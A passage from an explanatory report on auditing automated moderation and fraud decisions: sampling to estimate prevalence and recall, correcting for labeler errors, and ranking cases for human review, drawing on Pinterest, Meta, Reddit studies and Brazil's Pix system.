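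There may be tens of millions of items, so Pinterest draws the sample in a single pass. For each item, the software picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(*U*)/*w*, where *w* is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, but any item can be sampled.

The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums over the sampled items:

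estimated prevalence = Σ(*C* × *Y* / *p*) ÷ Σ(*C* / *p*)

Here *Y* is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The top sum estimates the views of violating content, and the bottom sum estimates all views. With Pinterest's settings the view counts cancel, and each sampled item's weight is proportional to one divided by its risk score (plus ε, which is tiny). Suppose a sample has four items with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and one of the items scoring 0.5 violates the policy. The weights are 2, 2, 10 and 20, so the estimate is 2/34, or 5.9%, although a quarter of the sampled items violate the policy.

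In this example, two of the four items supply 30 of the 34 in the bottom sum. Pinterest tracks this imbalance with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed counts, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 34² / (2² + 2² + 10² + 20²), or about 2.3, so the sample is about as informative as 2.3 equally weighted draws.

Relying too heavily on the score can therefore make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 shrank the margin of error by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was in violation, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the draws and the margin was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. They recommend the smallest γ that produces enough violations. When they made the risk score much less accurate, the margin widened by 63% while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.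 An inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the selection probabilities are known.

A language model then labels the sample. It receives the images or video frames, the title and a policy description that specialists have reviewed, and returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. After launch, people check a random part of each sample. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. Human labels also contain errors. In two policy areas, three people voting scored about 3 points higher than one person on a combined measure of precision and recall.

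Pinterest reports getting labels about 15 times faster than with a process that relied on people alone. The cost per thousand labels fell by about 95%, and measurements that used to be monthly or quarterly became daily. The weighted draw produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a 5% to 6.5% change in prevalence from one week to the next. Outsiders can check only the method, because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential.

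### Correcting for wrong labels

As the running example showed, a few wrong labels can double the estimate when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million views (0.1%) are of violating content, and the labeler recognizes 90% of violations but wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content. If it labeled every view, it would mark 900 violating views and 999 acceptable ones. More than half of its marks would be wrong, and the measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost double the truth. With a false positive rate of 1%, which would be good for many reviewers, the measured prevalence would be about 1.1%, or eleven times the truth.

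Missed violations distort the estimate less than false positives do. A labeler who missed half the violations but made no false positives would report half the true rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their instructions to the model mainly to reduce false positives. They also treat any sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect, so they have the model label the same items again and have specialists check the marked items that affect the estimate most.

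If the labeler's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the share of violations that the labeler recognizes and *f* is the share of acceptable items it wrongly marks. In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives back 0.1%.

The correction works only if the labeler marks a larger share of violations than of acceptable items, because if *r* equals *f*, its labels contain no information. Both rates must also come from the same kind of content and the same period as the sample they correct. If widely viewed posts are harder to judge, rates measured on a convenient set of old examples will be wrong, so Dobi and colleagues estimate them on items from the same weighted draw.

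When violations are rare, the operator must also know *f* very precisely. If the true false positive rate in the example were 0.15% and the operator assumed 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.16%, still more than 50% too high. To show that *f* is below 0.01%, by the rule of three, people would have to check 30,000 acceptable items and find that the labeler had marked none of them as violations. With small samples, the corrected prevalence can even be negative. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected number and applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

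It may take less work to have people check every item the labeler marks. In a plain random sample of 100,000 views, the labeler in the example would mark about 190, and reviewers could check those in a few hours. That would remove the false positives, apart from the reviewers' own mistakes, and leave only the missed violations to correct for.

### Using a model's own confidence

Many AI systems can state how confident they are in an answer, and the operator can use that confidence to group decisions into strata. In October 2026, Choi, Kuai and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*). The models' confidence often differed greatly from their accuracy. On a benchmark with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points.

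The estimates were still valid, because confidence only sorted the answers into groups and people checked a random sample from every group. If the model had given every answer the highest confidence, the groups would have been useless, but the estimate wouldn't have been biased. Checking only low-confidence answers would have missed the mistakes among the high-confidence ones.

Dividing checks among groups in proportion to their size can make an estimate slightly more accurate than a plain random sample would, but giving every group the same number of checks can make it less accurate. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. When reviewers estimated that figure from 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional checks, about 2.8 points with a plain random sample, and 4.56 points with equal checks per group.

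Choi and colleagues also asked whether using a second model as a judge could reduce the number of human labels. People would check enough of the judge's verdicts to measure its error rates, then correct for those errors with a method like Rogan and Gladen's. This took fewer human labels than a plain random audit of the same precision in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge on the text benchmark, and in none on the image benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet measuring its error rates precisely enough would have taken four times as many human labels as auditing the answers directly.

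This seems to conflict with Pinterest's savings because the comparisons differ. When Choi and colleagues calculate what a judge saves, they count all the human labels needed to correct its mistakes precisely. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure and checks that the labeler's errors stay within set limits. That is reasonable for following a trend if the labeler's errors stay stable, but it is weaker evidence of the actual prevalence. The benchmark questions are also very different from content moderation, and the models got far more than one in a thousand of them wrong.

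### Estimating recall

To estimate recall, an operator has to sample the cases the system passed, because the missed violations are among them. Wei and colleagues studied this problem because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining accuracy. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates that include these indicators, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025).

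Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be high even when a system is almost useless. Wei and colleagues built a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. It was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

They recommend reporting precision and recall instead, which takes two samples. A random sample of removed comments gives the precision, and multiplying this by the number of removals gives the number of violations caught. The filter removed 57,000 comments with a precision of 58%, so it caught about 33,000 toxic ones. A random sample of the comments left online gives the share that are violations, which was 4.1%, or about 67,000 comments. Recall is the 33,000 caught divided by the total of about 100,000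 violations, or about 33%. If reviewers estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, they can place recall between about 29% and 38%.

The method produced very different results across six Reddit communities. In r/politics, 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most about 10% of all such attacks. In r/legaladvice, the figures were 1.5% and 84%. The removal percentages are upper limits because Wei and colleagues had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. Stratifying by a classifier's score would require 15% to 42% fewer labels, although the classifier came from a different Reddit community.

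Recall is harder to estimate when errors are as rare as in the running example. Suppose that each day people review the 2,000 top-scoring decisions and find 400 errors, and the operator pays for 500 more reviews, drawn at random from the other 998,000 decisions. In a week, these extra reviews would find about two errors. Finding exactly two would suggest about 570 missed errors a day and a recall of 41%, close to the true 40%. But the 95% range for the number missed each day runs from about 70 to 2,060, so recall could be anywhere from 16% to 85%. To narrow that range much, the operator would need months of such sampling, or a score that still separates errors from correct decisions among the other 998,000.

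Meta's precision figure avoids this difficulty because it concerns only content the company has acted on. Meta may have two people label each sampled item, with a third to settle disagreements, and it publishes a 95% range. These steps make the figure a more reliable measure of wrongful removals, but it doesn't measure missed violations. A company that removes 1,000 posts, 910 of them correctly, will report 91% precision whether it left 100 violations online or 100,000. Meta's prevalence figures partly account for missed violations because they come from samples of what users see.

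### Small groups and rare disasters

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily decisions concern customers who write in Portuguese, and 2% of those are wrong. This group then accounts for 200 of the day's 1,000 errors. A week's random audit of 3,500 decisions will include about 35 from the group, and there is an even chance that none of them is wrong. The rule of three applies within groups too, so 35 reviews without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of more than 8%. If the operator draws a separate sample of 300 decisions from this group, reviewers will find about six errors. Separate sampling only works for groups that somebody has thought to define and that the records identify, and each new group needs its own sample.

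Random audits are also nearly useless for finding rare catastrophic errors. If the system makes one such error in ten million decisions, it makes one every ten days. An audit of 500 decisions a day has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including each one, so reviewers would see one about every 55 years. Waymo has a similar problem with severe collisions, which human drivers have only once every several million miles. It replays recorded driving in simulation under many altered conditions, such as a slightly different speed when a traffic light turns yellow, to produce dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road.

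Random audits catch few ordinary errors, though they may deter people who would exploit a predictable rule. Preventing more harm requires a way to choose which of the remaining cases people should review.

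## Ranking cases by the harm a review would prevent

A review prevents harm only if the decision was wrong, the mistake would have hurt someone, and the reviewer corrects it in time. After setting aside review capacity for mandatory reviews and random audits, the operator can rank the remaining cases by these three factors and by how long each review takes.

### What one review is worth

Let *p* be the chance that an automated decision is wrong, *H* the harm if the wrong decision stands, and *c* the chance that a reviewer recognizes the mistake and corrects it in time. Without a review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With a review it is *p* × *H* × (1 − *c*), because some mistakes get past the reviewer or come to light too late. The review therefore prevents *p* × *H* × *c* on average. Since reviewers' time is limited, a review that takes twice as long has to prevent twice as much harm to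 be equally worthwhile. If the review takes *t* minutes,

value per minute = *p* × *H* × *c* / *t*

Reviewing cases in this order prevents the most harm, or very nearly the most, as long as each review is short compared with the total time available.

Suppose a social media platform's software has just made five decisions, and the platform measures harm in points on a scale of its own:

| Decision | Chance it is wrong | Harm if it stands | Chance of correction in time | Minutes | Value per minute |
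|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left up a scam advertisement that is spreading fast | 20% | 2,000 | 60% | 2 | 120 |
| Left up a possible threat to a named person | 5% | 5,000 | 80% | 4 | 50 |
| Removed a post about a protest that ends in an hour | 40% | 500 | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| Left up a long video that may incite violence | 30% | 1,000 | 80% | 40 | 6 |
| Left up an ambiguous joke | 50% | 20 | 90% | 3 | 3 |

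The software's confidence is lowest for the joke, which is also the decision most likely to be wrong, yet reviewing it is worth the least. A reviewer with eight minutes who follows the last column will check the advertisement, the threat and the protest post, and prevent an average of 460 points of harm. A reviewer who starts with the lowest-confidence cases will spend five minutes on the joke and the protest post, prevent 29 points, and have three minutes left for the video. Reviewing the video would prevent as much harm as reviewing the advertisement, but it takes 20 times as long.

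Reviews can also do harm, because a reviewer sometimes reverses a correct decision. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 2% of the acceptable posts they see, and each wrongful removal does 10 points of harm. Reviewing the threat would then cause about 0.2 points of harm on average, far less than the 200 it would prevent. But if a joke has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking the rules, reviewing it would prevent about 0.002 points of harm and cause about 0.2, so it is better not to review it.

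The ranking also depends on how the platform values different harms. If it set the harm of an overlooked threat at 15,000 points, the threat would move ahead of the advertisement. The ranking depends just as much on the probabilities, which often come from separate models for scams, threats and other violations. If only 2% of the advertisements that the scam model rates at 20% are scams, reviewing this one is worth 12 points a minute instead of 120. The platform therefore needs to calibrate the models, adjusting their scores so that the same number means the same risk whichever model produced it.

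### Meta's ranking system in 2022

Meta's paper *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually detailed account of a ranking system of this kind, used to choose posts for the company's roughly 15,000 reviewers. They checked more than 2 million pieces of content a day in December 2021. At first, Meta gave each type of violation its own risk score and a fixed share of the reviewers, but this couldn't keep up as violations changed. Meta then ranked everything with a single model, which was more accurate overall but less precise for some violations than the specialized models.

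The 2022 system combined all the models and ranked posts by what Meta called integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Severity is zero for a post that breaks no rule and higher for worse violations. Before a review, severity is a prediction that reflects both the chance of a violation and how bad it would be. Meta tuned the constant added to the number of views so that severe posts with few viewers would still rank high. Suppose a spam video with a severity of 1 will get 100,000 views, and a terrorist recruitment post with a severity of 200 will get 50. Without the constant, the video has a value of 100,000 and the recruitment post 10,000. With a constant of 1,000, the values are 101,000 and 210,000, so the recruitment post ranks first. The published formula has no term for the length of a review or the chance that the reviewer makes a mistake.

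The system calibrated the models by dividing each model's scores into ranges and giving each range a multiplier based on how severe reviewers had found the posts in it. For example, a post that a hate speech model scored 0.6 could rank above one that a nudity model scored 0.9 if reviewers had removed most posts with that hate speech score and found most posts with that nudity score harmless. When several models flagged a post, the system used the highest of its adjusted scores.

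Meta learned the true severity of a post only if a person reviewed it, so it could not learn how useful a model was if nobody reviewed that model's posts. The system therefore added a margin to each multiplier, and this margin was large when reviewers had labeled few posts in that range. Four times as many labels roughly halved the margin. A new model's posts therefore ranked high at first, but they soon ranked lower if reviewers found them harmless. This is a bandit algorithm, which tries uncertain options while mostly using those that have worked best. The system updated its multipliers every five minutes and gave less weight to older labels.

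This let Meta use a rough new model almost immediately. After the 2021 final of the European football championship, users posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so Meta's staff wrote one that looked for those emojis in discussions of football. The bandit learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give the new model, and could lower that weight again once the racist comments subsided.

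Whenever a reviewer became free, the system chose the post whose integrity value was changing fastest, which was not always the post with the highest value. Suppose one post will get 300,000 views spread evenly over a month, and an equally severe one will get 50,000, nearly all within the next hour. Waiting an hour allows about 400 more views of the first post but nearly 50,000 of the second, so the reviewer should start with the second.

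Meta compared the bandit with its single-model ranking from 9 to 20 August 2021, on about 2.1 million review jobs. With the same number of reviewers, the bandit raised total integrity value by 13%. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that matching this with the single-model ranking would have taken about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year, the work of about 390 people at 2,000 hours each.

Although the test was large, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true improvement could have been negligible. Integrity value is also Meta's own measure, and the bandit was built to increase it. A higher total means less harm only if the severity values and the constant are about right. Meta also dropped Dari, Pashto and Urdu partway through the test because of "world events", presumably the Taliban's capture of Kabul that week, so the result doesn't cover the kind of crisis in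 which ranking may matter most.

### Meta's shift to language models

In November 2024, Meta still listed severity, speed of sharing and the likelihood of a violation as the main factors in choosing what people reviewed first. TechRound, citing Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, reported that Meta had begun using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules.

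In March 2026, Meta announced that it would gradually move to "AI-first enforcement", in which a new system takes over only after consistently outperforming the existing methods in tests. The company said the new systems covered the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much banned sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. RTÉ reported that Meta also planned to rely less on outside contractors over the next few years, although people would still review some content. The contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

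By June 2026, Meta had replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models, and it planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta said its aim was quality. In the company's tests since March, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

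Some employees disagreed. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports internal complaints that the models blocked or hid harmless posts. In November, staff told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half their former size and that the software often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarizes their account and Meta's reply, which repeated the 13% and 10% figures. Both sides may be right, because those figures are averages, and fewer mistakes in English could outweigh more mistakes in a language with few users.

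The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, had raised related concerns when Meta announced the plan. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they warned that AI still has difficulty with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and that safeguards might not adapt quickly enough to a sudden crisis. They asked Meta to audit regularly how the systems actually perform and to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

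A first check by a language model also changes which cases people should review. In the invented example, suppose a model corrects nine in ten mistakes about scam advertisements but can't judge threats any better than the original software. The chance that an advertisement is still wrongly online after the model's check falls from 20% to about 2%, so a human review of it is now worth about 12 points a minute, while reviewing the threat is still worth 50. People should spend more of their time on the kinds of cases the model handles badly. But if the model also decides which cases leave the queue, its high-confidence mistakes never reach a reviewer, and the company needs random audits or appeals to find them.

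### Why a queue changes which cases to send

The formula assumes that a reviewer is free to start at once. When reviewers are busy, each new case also delays others. Suppose reviewing a new post takes 36 seconds and would prevent 50 points of harm if the post went to the front of the queue. If 100 other posts are waiting and each does an average of one point of harm per minute, the delay adds 60 points of harm, so the review does more harm than good. If only 20 posts are waiting, the delay adds 12 points and the review is worthwhile.

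*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) bases a selection rule on this idea. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds for predicted harm. Software removes posts above the higher threshold, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Because the thresholds don't change with the number of posts or available reviewers, reviewers get more posts than they can handle at busy times and sit idle at quiet times, when they could be catching mistakes among the posts the software handled alone.

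Borderline posts may also be the wrong ones to send for review. If half the posts of one type do one point of harm and the other half do one point of good, the average is zero and the type is exactly borderline. But whether the software keeps or removes them all, its mistakes lose only half a point per post on average. In another type, nine posts in ten do 20 points of good and one in ten does 80 points of harm. The average is 10 points of good, so the software keeps them all, which allows an average of 8 points of harm per post. Reviewing the second type prevents 16 times as much harm per post, although its average is far from the borderline.

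Lykouris and Weng calculate the harm that the software's best guess would cause over the time people will see the post. They send the post to review only if that harm, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. The threshold for review therefore rises as the queue grows. When a reviewer becomes free, the next post comes from the type with the longest queue, after queue lengths are adjusted for how long each type takes to review.

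They prove that under their rule, a platform's average excess loss grows at most with the square root of how long posts stay in view. If the platform instead leaves everything to software or sends everything to people, the loss can grow in proportion to that time. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the loss under either of those policies can become 100 times as large, while the limit under the rule rises tenfold. The proof assumes that reviewers always recognize the true harm, and the evidence for the rule's practical advantage comes from simulations.

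Reviews also improve later automated decisions, which the formula for a single case leaves out. If software wrongly keeps 10,000 similar posts a week, a few reviews may be enough to correct all of them. Lykouris and Weng criticize methods like Meta's 2022 bandit for ignoring this benefit. The uncertainty margin in these methods raises a post's rank because the post may be harmful, but it doesn't count how the post's label would improve decisions about future ones. Lykouris and Weng add a priority queue, which holds at most one post at a time, for types of posts that the software may be wrongly keeping or removing.

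### Testing value against uncertainty

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) tested whether ranking by value finds better cases than ranking by uncertainty. They start from the point that a second opinion is useful only if it could change what happens next. Suppose missing a disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so doctors treat anyone with more than a 1-in-6 chance of having it. Software gives one patient a 60% chance, and a radiologist's opinion might move that to 30% or 90%. The doctors will treat the patient either way. Another patient has a 20% chance, which a radiologist might lower to 8%. The software is more certain about the second patient, but only that patient's treatment could change after a review.

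They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with an image classifier and five radiologists, looking for five conditions. For each radiologist, they took the majority opinion of the other four as the truth. Their method predicted how the radiologist might answer and how much better the resulting decision would be. The table gives the improvement per 100 images when a radiologist reviewed 20 of them. When all mistakes are treated as equally bad, one point is one more correct decision. In the other two rows, one kind of mistake is treated as worse, and the decision that avoids it counts five points.

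| Cost of mistakes | Ranked by expected change in the decision | Ranked by closeness to the treatment threshold | Ranked by uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 16.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 19.1 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 |

When a missed disease and a false alarm were equally bad, ranking by expected change beat ranking by uncertainty in 22 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a missed disease was worse, most of the advantage over ranking by uncertainty came from using the right treatment threshold, and predicting the radiologist's answer added little. When a false alarm was worse, the classifier was rarely confident enough to recommend treatment and the radiologists' opinions seldom changed the decision, so hardly any reviews were useful. An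 operator can therefore get much of the benefit by working out how bad each mistake is and reviewing the cases closest to the resulting threshold.

The classifier was wrong far more often than most systems in commercial use. Reviewing 20 images at random corrected between seven and eight decisions, whereas in the running example only about one in 1,000 randomly reviewed cases contains an error. When errors are that rare, many of them may have high confidence scores that put them far from any threshold, and neither method would find those.

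A similar result comes from hiring. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* compared several ways to find decisions that depended on a candidate's sex, race or age. One score measured what share of the decision rested on those traits. Given one decision that the traits had changed and one that they hadn't, it ranked the changed one higher only 26.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Many candidates with high scores were so far below the cutoff that they would have been rejected anyway. A score that measured how far the traits had moved the candidate's rating ranked the changed decision higher 96.3% of the time, and ranking by closeness to the cutoff alone did so 88.3% of the time.

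The top 5% of decisions ranked by the score for this shift contained 55% of the harmed candidates, but the rest were much harder to find. Finding 80% of the harmed candidates required reviewing 34% of decisions, and finding 90% required reviewing 54%. The test used census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application, and a scoring model trained for the experiment.

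The test also defined harm in a way that favors the ranking. It counted a candidate as harmed if the software rejected them but would have accepted them with the traits set to those of the favored group, and the ranking uses the same recalculation. Software could find all of these candidates without a ranking by listing every rejection that the recalculation reverses. These made up only 0.9% of all decisions. People would still have to judge whether each change in result was unfair, and whether apparently neutral facts such as working hours had carried further bias into the decision.

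In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a case people should check. They had language models rate ten aspects of each of about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, such as originality and the strength of the evidence, and used the ratings to predict the average score from human reviewers. Predictions from the AI ratings alone were off by about 0.7 points on average. Adding the human rating of one well-chosen aspect reduced this error to below 0.55. Predictions that used OpenAI's models needed two or three human ratings to be about as accurate as those from all ten human ratings, while predictions that used Google's less accurate Gemini 2.0 Flash needed four or five.

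The best rules chose aspects that mattered for the final score and that the AI ratings predicted poorly. A rule that chose the aspects where people were expected to disagree most with the AI did worse, because some of those disagreements hardly affected the score. Choosing different aspects for each paper also did worse than using the same few for all of them, since 3,400 papers were too few to learn the more complicated rule. However, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the ratings from complete reviews instead of asking reviewers to rate only some aspects, and a reviewer who only has to judge originality might do it less carefully.

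### Small language groups and severe harm to a few people

Ranking by views can systematically neglect small groups. Suppose two equally severe posts incite violence against a minority, one in a language with a million speakers and the other in a language with 100 million. If each reaches 1% of the speakers, the first gets 10,000 views and the second a million, so without a constant the second has 100 times the integrity value. Yet the first may be just as dangerous to the people it targets. Views measure harm reasonably well when each viewer suffers a little, as with disturbing images, but poorly when one viewer can do the harm, as when someone publishes a woman's address and her violent former husband sees it.

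Meta's constant was meant for severe posts that few people see. It helps only if the models score those posts as severe, which is less likely in a language with little training data. A post that the models score too low may never reach a reviewer, and then it produces no label for training them. The uncertainty margin in the 2022 system reduces this problem for ranges of scores with few labels, but it applies to all of a model's scores, whatever the language. If a hate speech model works well in English and badly in Burmese, plentiful English labels can make the margin small for both languages.

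Language also limits which reviewers can take a case. Meta ran its 2021 test in separate markets, most of them defined by language, so a Burmese post probably competed for review mainly with other Burmese posts. The number of reviewers Meta employs for each language may therefore matter more to small groups than the ranking formula does. Meta's answer in 2026 is to use AI that covers far more languages than its earlier systems did, but the employees' complaints about other languages concern accuracy, which wider coverage doesn't guarantee.

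An operator can reserve a minimum number of reviews for each language or group and compare the results. Shah and colleagues recommend a check of this kind for any ranking by value, because a wrong or disputed estimate of harm will take reviews away from some populations. According to the formula, some of the reserved reviews would have prevented more harm elsewhere, so a minimum is easier to justify when the operator has little evidence that its harm estimates for the group are right.

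### Cross-check and extra review for powerful users

Critics of Meta's cross-check program made the opposite complaint, that it gave extra protection to people who already had influence. Meta started the program in 2013 to avoid wrongly removing important content. If its systems or reviewers flagged a post by someone on a cross-check list, other reviewers examined the post before the company acted. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports that the lists covered about 660,000 users and organizations in October 2021. They included journalists, politicians and human rights defenders, as well as high-value advertisers, whom Meta listed partly "to protect revenue".

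Meta argues that wrongly removing the page of a large group or a well-known publisher affects many people, and that political dissidents need protection from opponents who report their posts in bulk. The value formula supports both arguments. But a large audience also makes it more harmful to leave a forbidden post online, and under cross-check the post stays visible while it waits for another review. If a politician with a million followers writes a post that is as likely to break the rules as not, the large audience increases the harm of either mistake, and a delay in removing the post may do more damage than a wrongful removal that Meta reverses an hour later. Advertising revenue measures the cost to Meta, which may have little to do with the harm to users. A shop with 200 followers could lose most of its income if Meta wrongly removed its page, but would be unlikely to get onto a cross-check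 list.

The lists were also loosely controlled, and until September 2020 most Meta employees could add someone. The company then restricted this to a designated group and started checking each year who still qualified. In 2021 it began opening part of cross-check to all users through a ranking based on the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance of a mistake, the predicted reach and the sensitivity of the user or page. By that October, most cross-check reviews came from this ranking. Cross-check handled several thousand reviews a day in total, far fewer than the millions of posts Meta acted on.

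Meta's new ranking is closer to ranking by the harm a review would prevent, because an unknown user's post can qualify if a wrongful removal seems likely and serious. However, Meta based its measure of a user's sensitivity largely on the old lists, so listed users kept an advantage. After the Oversight Board published its opinion on cross-check in December 2022, Meta committed to consulting civil society groups on whom to list and to using reviewers who know the language and region wherever possible. It also promised time limits for reviews, which would shorten the time that listed users' forbidden posts stay online. As of November 2024, Meta's description of the program still included high-value advertisers among those eligible for extra review.

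## Fraud detection: setting thresholds when the truth is known only for some cases

Fraud teams commonly sort payments with two thresholds, as platforms do with posts. Software approves payments with low risk scores, blocks those with high ones, and sends the rest to an analyst. Banks can treat online applications for new accounts the same way. Whoever sets the thresholds has bank records that show the true outcome for only some of the cases.

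### Two thresholds from three costs

Suppose a payment of $500 has a chance *p* of being fraudulent. Approving a fraud costs *F* = $500, refusing an honest customer costs *G* = $50, and a review costs *R* = $5. Analysts stop *s* = 85% of the frauds they review and wrongly refuse *w* = 3% of the honest payments. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) assumes these two rates for payments from hijacked accounts.

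| Action | Expected cost | Cost at a 10% chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | *pF* | $50.00 |
| Block | (1 − *p*)*G* | $45.00 |
| Review | *R* + *p*(1 − *s*)*F* + (1 − *p*)*wG* | $13.85 |

Setting the cost of a review equal to the cost of each automatic action gives the two thresholds:

approve below *p* = (*R* + *wG*) / (*sF* + *wG*)

block above *p* = ((1 − *w*)*G* − *R*) / ((1 − *s*)*F* + (1 − *w*)*G*)

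Here the bank should approve payments with less than a 1.5% chance of fraud, block those above 35%, and review the rest. If analysts never made mistakes, the range for review would run from 1% to 90%. The upper threshold is lower than that because analysts miss 15% of frauds, and among very risky payments those misses cost the bank more than it saves by not blocking honest customers. For scams in which the fraudster persuades the account holder to make the payment, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts stop only 55% of frauds, which narrows the range to between 2.4% and 16%.

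To estimate *s* and *w*, a bank has to track what its analysts do. Lonkar recommends separately recording the machine errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, and the correct results they change.

The cost of refusing an honest customer is the hardest to estimate. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) cites a study in which 26% of shoppers whose cards were declined bought less from that merchant afterward, and 32% stopped buying there. The paper's own calculation counts only lost card fees, at 1.75% of the amount on half of the refused purchases. For a $500 payment, that averages about $4.40, which is less than the $5 cost of a review. A bank that counted only those fees would not pay to review a $500 payment to avoid wrongly refusing it, and would block any payment with more than about a 0.9% chance of fraud.

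With *G* at $50 and no analysts, the two thresholds become one at *G* / (*F* + *G*), or 9.1%. A bank can also work backward from a threshold to the cost ratio it implies. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) started from a rule that software may flag at most 5% of honest applicants for a bank account, which put the threshold at a score of 0.051. By the same formula, that threshold makes sense only if missing one fraud is as bad as wrongly flagging about 19 honest people. A manager who finds this ratio unreasonable should change the 5% limit, especially since a refused applicant may be left without a bank account or credit.

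### When analysts run short

The thresholds above assume that the bank can always get another review for $5. Suppose 800 payments a day fall between them, but the analysts can check only 300. The bank can add a surcharge to the cost of a review in the formulas and raise it until only 300 payments a day fall between the thresholds. With a surcharge of $10, the range for review narrows from 1.5%–35% to 3.9%–27%. The software now decides some cases that an analyst would have checked, so it approves more fraudulent payments and blocks more legitimate ones. At a surcharge of about $32, the thresholds meet at 9.1% and no payment goes to an analyst.

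Zeimarani and colleagues simulated the effect of a shortage of analysts on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A completed Pix transfer is final, and in 2025 victims whose complaints were accepted recovered only 9% of the disputed money through the official recovery scheme. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. In the simulation, a held transfer goes through if no analyst decides in time.

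One rule in the simulation used two fixed thresholds, one for review and a higher one for blocking. Another sent fewer transfers to analysts as the queue grew, much as Lykouris and Weng proposed for content moderation. Victims lost 79% of the money at stake if the bank let every transfer through. With six analysts, they lost 12% under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-based one. With three analysts, they lost 32% and 31% respectively, and 77% of alerts under the fixed rule expired before anyone looked at them.

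Only the fixed rule could block a transfer without an analyst, so the comparison isn't purely about queues. This ability helped the rule when the scores were good. But when Zeimarani and colleagues added a great deal of noise to the scores, so many transfers shared the highest score that the rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones in 20 days. Total losses, including the harm to customers from these blocks, came to 7.8 times the money the fraudsters were trying to steal, far more than if every transfer had been let through.

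When the same number of analysts worked at all times of day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Scheduling the same total hours to follow the volume of payments reduced this to 2%. All these results depend on assumptions about how quickly and accurately analysts work, for which Zeimarani and colleagues found no public data.

### What a bank never learns about the payments it blocks

The thresholds are useful only if a score of 10% means that about one in ten payments with that score is fraudulent. To check this, the bank needs to know which payments were fraudulent, and how much it can find out about a payment depends on how it handled that payment.

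If the software blocks a payment or an analyst refuses it, the bank never finds out whether it was honest, because nobody can dispute a payment that didn't happen. This is the problem of selective labels, where the truth is known only for cases that were allowed to proceed.
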